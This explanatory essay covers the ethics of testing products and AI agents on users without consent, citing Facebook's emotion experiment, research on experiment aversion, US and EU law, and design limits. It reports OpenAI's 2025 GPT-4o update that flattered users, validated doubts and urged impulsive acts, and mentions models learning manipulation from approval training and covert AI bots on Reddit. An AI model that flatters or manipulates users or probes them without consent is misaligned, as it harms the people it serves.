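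Nobody had asked these people whether they wanted to take part. The researchers argued that the users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked, decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research, but worried that Facebook hadn't fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

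The average effect was tiny. But the experiment counted words, which are only a rough guide to mood, and an average can't show whether the week was worse for someone who was already depressed.

### Testing chatbots on their users

Facebook's experiment was an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compares how they react. AI companies run A/B tests too. According to Interconnects AI, OpenAI's checks before a release include measuring how long a small set of real users spend with a new model and how they rate it.

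In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its engineers made many versions and tested a handful on users. People preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Management approved it anyway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*.

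OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had also started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. The company needed to know which version was good for people, and the A/B test, though accurate, measured only which one they liked.

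OpenAI then promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but less when they grow attached to an assistant that doesn't benefit them.

Companies also learn from ordinary conversations. OpenAI trains its models on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't train on business customers' data. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a blog post, points out that opting out doesn't affect data OpenAI has already used. In September 2026, some users reported that the setting had turned back on without their changing it. OpenAI says it respects people's choices.

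ChatGPT's users at least know that they are talking to a machine. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that researchers had secretly put AI bots on a popular Reddit forum, where people had no reason to think they were in an experiment.

### Do people object to experiments?

Facebook's software already selected which posts people saw, and the company kept changing how it did so. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether people object more to an experiment than to either of the things it compares.

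In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and others read that he put up a poster in every treatment room. The rest read that he assigned patients at random to either the badges or the posters. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge scored 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74.

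The researchers found a similar pattern in six of seven areas outside hospitals. The table shows the percentage of people who objected in five of the seven:

| Subject | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | Experiment comparing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car design | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 |
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 |
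| Basic income (no significant effect) | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 |

In four studies, Meyer and colleagues also analysed people's reasons. Eighteen per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a single policy did, although nobody had asked the people affected by that policy either.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. If some people dislike A and others dislike B, an experiment that uses both will upset both groups. The table fits this explanation, because in every row the objections to A and B add up to more than the objections to the experiment. For retirement plans, they add up to 38.8 per cent, against 36.8 per cent for the experiment. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how each person would have rated their less preferred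 policy, the average was 3.44, almost the same as the experiment's 3.48.

They also criticise the hospital story because the director who runs the experiment has two ways to save lives and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason. The other versions never mention a second option.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical criticism by having 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In every scenario but self-driving cars, four of the five, people on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked less. The four included genetic testing and retirement plans, where the reanalysis had found no such aversion. Across all scenarios, 24 per cent of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, 37 per cent ranked the experiment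 best of the three, while 44 per cent ranked it worst.

The effect also depends on how researchers describe the experiment. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven further studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis. Their exact repeat of an earlier study gave the same result, but six versions with different wording and more response options showed no general aversion to experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the six versions changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

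In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public. Depending on the scenario, between 28 and 57 per cent rated the experiment below both alternatives. Aversion was weakest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody could assume that doctors already knew what worked.

People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose to run it. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) examines a German programme that helps poor households replace old fridges. Officials could encourage people to take part with a letter or with a reminder inside the fridge, or they could randomly assign households to one or the other and compare the results. 39 per cent of participants considered the experiment the most moral option, but 61 per cent of another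 group said they would choose it. When 500 people voted on what would happen to 200 real households, 72 per cent chose the experiment, as did 67 per cent of 75 policy experts.

But those voters were deciding for households that had no vote. The study shows that many people will accept an experiment on others to get information, but it doesn't show that the people being tested would agree to it.

### The case for testing and the case against

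Acting on an untested guess can hurt people too. Suppose a company has a million users and two versions of an assistant. One version gives each user one bad answer a week and the other gives none, but the company doesn't know which is which. If it picks one at random and keeps it without checking, the expected number of bad answers is 500,000 every week. If it gives each version to half its users for a week and then keeps the better one, there will be 500,000 bad answers in the first week and none afterwards. Under either plan, each user has an even chance of getting the worse version in the first week.

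Meyer and colleagues describe how Pearson, an education company, showed some students encouraging messages in its software and others none, and drew criticism for experimenting on them. The students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had skipped the test for fear of criticism and followed its instincts, it might have given everyone the worse version. In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a talk about the research, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations with captive audiences, such as schools and health systems, often have a duty to test what they impose.

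This argument works only if the test measures what matters. OpenAI's comparison didn't, and it led the company to give everyone the more sycophantic version. The test also mustn't impose a burden that people wouldn't otherwise face. The assistant's users would have received one of the two versions anyway, but the owner who sees a robot carrying off their papers is alarmed only because the robot is testing their reaction.

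The case against testing is that people shouldn't have to take risks for other people's benefit without agreeing to it. Imposing either version without asking may also have been wrong, so the fact that the company could have done that is a weak defense of testing. Someone who demands consent both for tests and for untested policies is being consistent, and Meyer and colleagues accept that people can reasonably demand it for untested policies.

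Two options can also be equally good on average and still suit different people. Meyer and colleagues mention the trial that compared removing a whole breast with removing only the tumour. Many women would have had strong feelings about which operation they received, even if survival was the same. This matters especially for an agent learning preferences, since it runs tests because people may want different things.

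### Who benefits, who pays and who can refuse

Subtracting the burden of a test from its benefit makes sense when the same person receives both, as the owner of the desk does. The nudging car burdens the other driver for someone else's benefit, so even a positive total doesn't give that driver a reason to accept the test. An agent therefore needs people's agreement most when somebody else will benefit.

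Asking for consent also gives the agent information, because people usually know better than it does how much a test will bother them. If people can refuse without losing anything, those who expect to suffer most can stay out. But they need to know what they are agreeing to, and people learn very little about a later experiment on their emotions from a data policy they accept when they open an account.

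Reversibility limits the damage when the agent's estimate is wrong. If a test imposes a burden of 1 a day and someone stops it after three days, the total burden is 3. Stopping a test does less to limit effects that continue after it ends. OpenAI could replace its model within days, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

A test can also change what it is meant to measure, as when a nudge startles a distracted driver into paying attention. Such a test burdens the driver and produces misleading information, so it is harder to justify even when the burden is small.

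Consent can make up for a lack of personal benefit, as it does when people volunteer for medical trials. Without consent, each option should be acceptable on its own to the people affected, and any extra burden should be trivial and easy to reverse. Comparing two menu layouts would meet these conditions, but Facebook's experiment of hiding friends' posts to see whether people became less cheerful would not. The effect turned out to be tiny, but Facebook didn't know this beforehand, since it ran the experiment to find out how large the effect was.

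### What the law covers

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies fund or conduct. It defines research as systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that privately compares two versions of its product, whatever the risk to users. It probably wouldn't cover a household robot that experiments on its owner to learn their tastes, either.

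Even where the rule applies, an ethics board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, wouldn't be feasible otherwise and won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers should tell people about the study afterwards. Vogt and colleagues note that boards commonly grant these waivers for low-risk trials, partly because a trial limited to volunteers may not show how a policy would work for everyone.

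Ethics boards sometimes focus on privacy rather than on how the test affects people. For *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, researchers used Meta's A/B testing system to test persuasive vaccine adverts in six countries without seeking consent. Their university's board approved this because the researchers would see only aggregate data. That protected people's identities, but it didn't affect whether the adverts were fair to those who saw them.

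Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, whether or not anyone calls it an experiment. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act separately bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

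The ban covers distortion that a system causes, even if that isn't the system's objective. It could therefore apply to models that learn to manipulate users through training on their approval, although lawyers might dispute whether a technique is purposefully manipulative if nobody designed it. But most of the tests described here would not be banned. It is inconsiderate for a robot to pick up papers to provoke a reaction, but doing so doesn't impair anyone's judgement or cause significant harm.

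The Act's rules on testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions come closer to what is needed. They generally require informed consent, let people withdraw, and require that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. But they apply to listed uses such as hiring and education, not to every chatbot or household robot.

### Making tests less harmful

Designers can include the person's burden in the agent's score. In the office example, this made asking better than picking up the papers. But scoring the burden can still justify sacrificing one person for the benefit of many. If a piece of information is worth 0.01 to each of a million users, its total value is 10,000, which outweighs a burden of 5,000 on one person. The agent therefore also needs a limit on what it may do to any individual, however useful the result.

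An agent can often avoid a probe by asking about a hypothetical case, such as whether the owner would mind if it threw away old printouts. In Chlond and colleagues' study, answers to a hypothetical choice were fairly close to real votes (61 per cent against 72), while answers about morality were much further off. This suggests that an agent should ask people what they would choose, not what they approve of. But people in the study were choosing how to treat other households, which is different from predicting their own alarm at a robot. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of patients' and the public's views, found that about half of Americans surveyed opposed such research in general, yet more than half said they would take part themselves.

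Designers can set limits in advance on probes that could cause serious harm, and these limits need to cover the whole deployment. A one-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone may look acceptable for a single probe, but a fleet of cars that makes a million such probes would injure 100 people on average. Someone also needs the authority to stop a test or a release when the measurements look good but the behaviour doesn't. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers.

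Disclosure gives people a chance to refuse. Rethinking Clinical Trials summarises a suggestion from Meyer's talk, which is to tell patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and ask whether they would help find out. But Vogt and colleagues found that many people object to such experiments even when the researchers will obtain consent. Asking for consent can also make the results less representative, because people who dislike experiments are less likely to volunteer. OpenAI accepted some of this loss of representativeness when it promised, after withdrawing its update, to add a testing phase that users could choose to join.

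Telling people about a test beforehand can change how they react to it. An owner who knows the robot is only pretending to throw away the papers won't protest as they otherwise would. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining the experiment afterwards in such cases. A robot could also get general consent in advance. The owner might agree to occasional harmless tests over the next month, rule out any that involve private papers, and keep the right to end the arrangement at any time. The robot would then explain each test once it was over.

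A pedestrian or a driver in the next lane has no chance to agree to anything before the machine acts. To protect them, designers therefore have to rely on strict limits and on having the machine only watch when watching would tell it enough.
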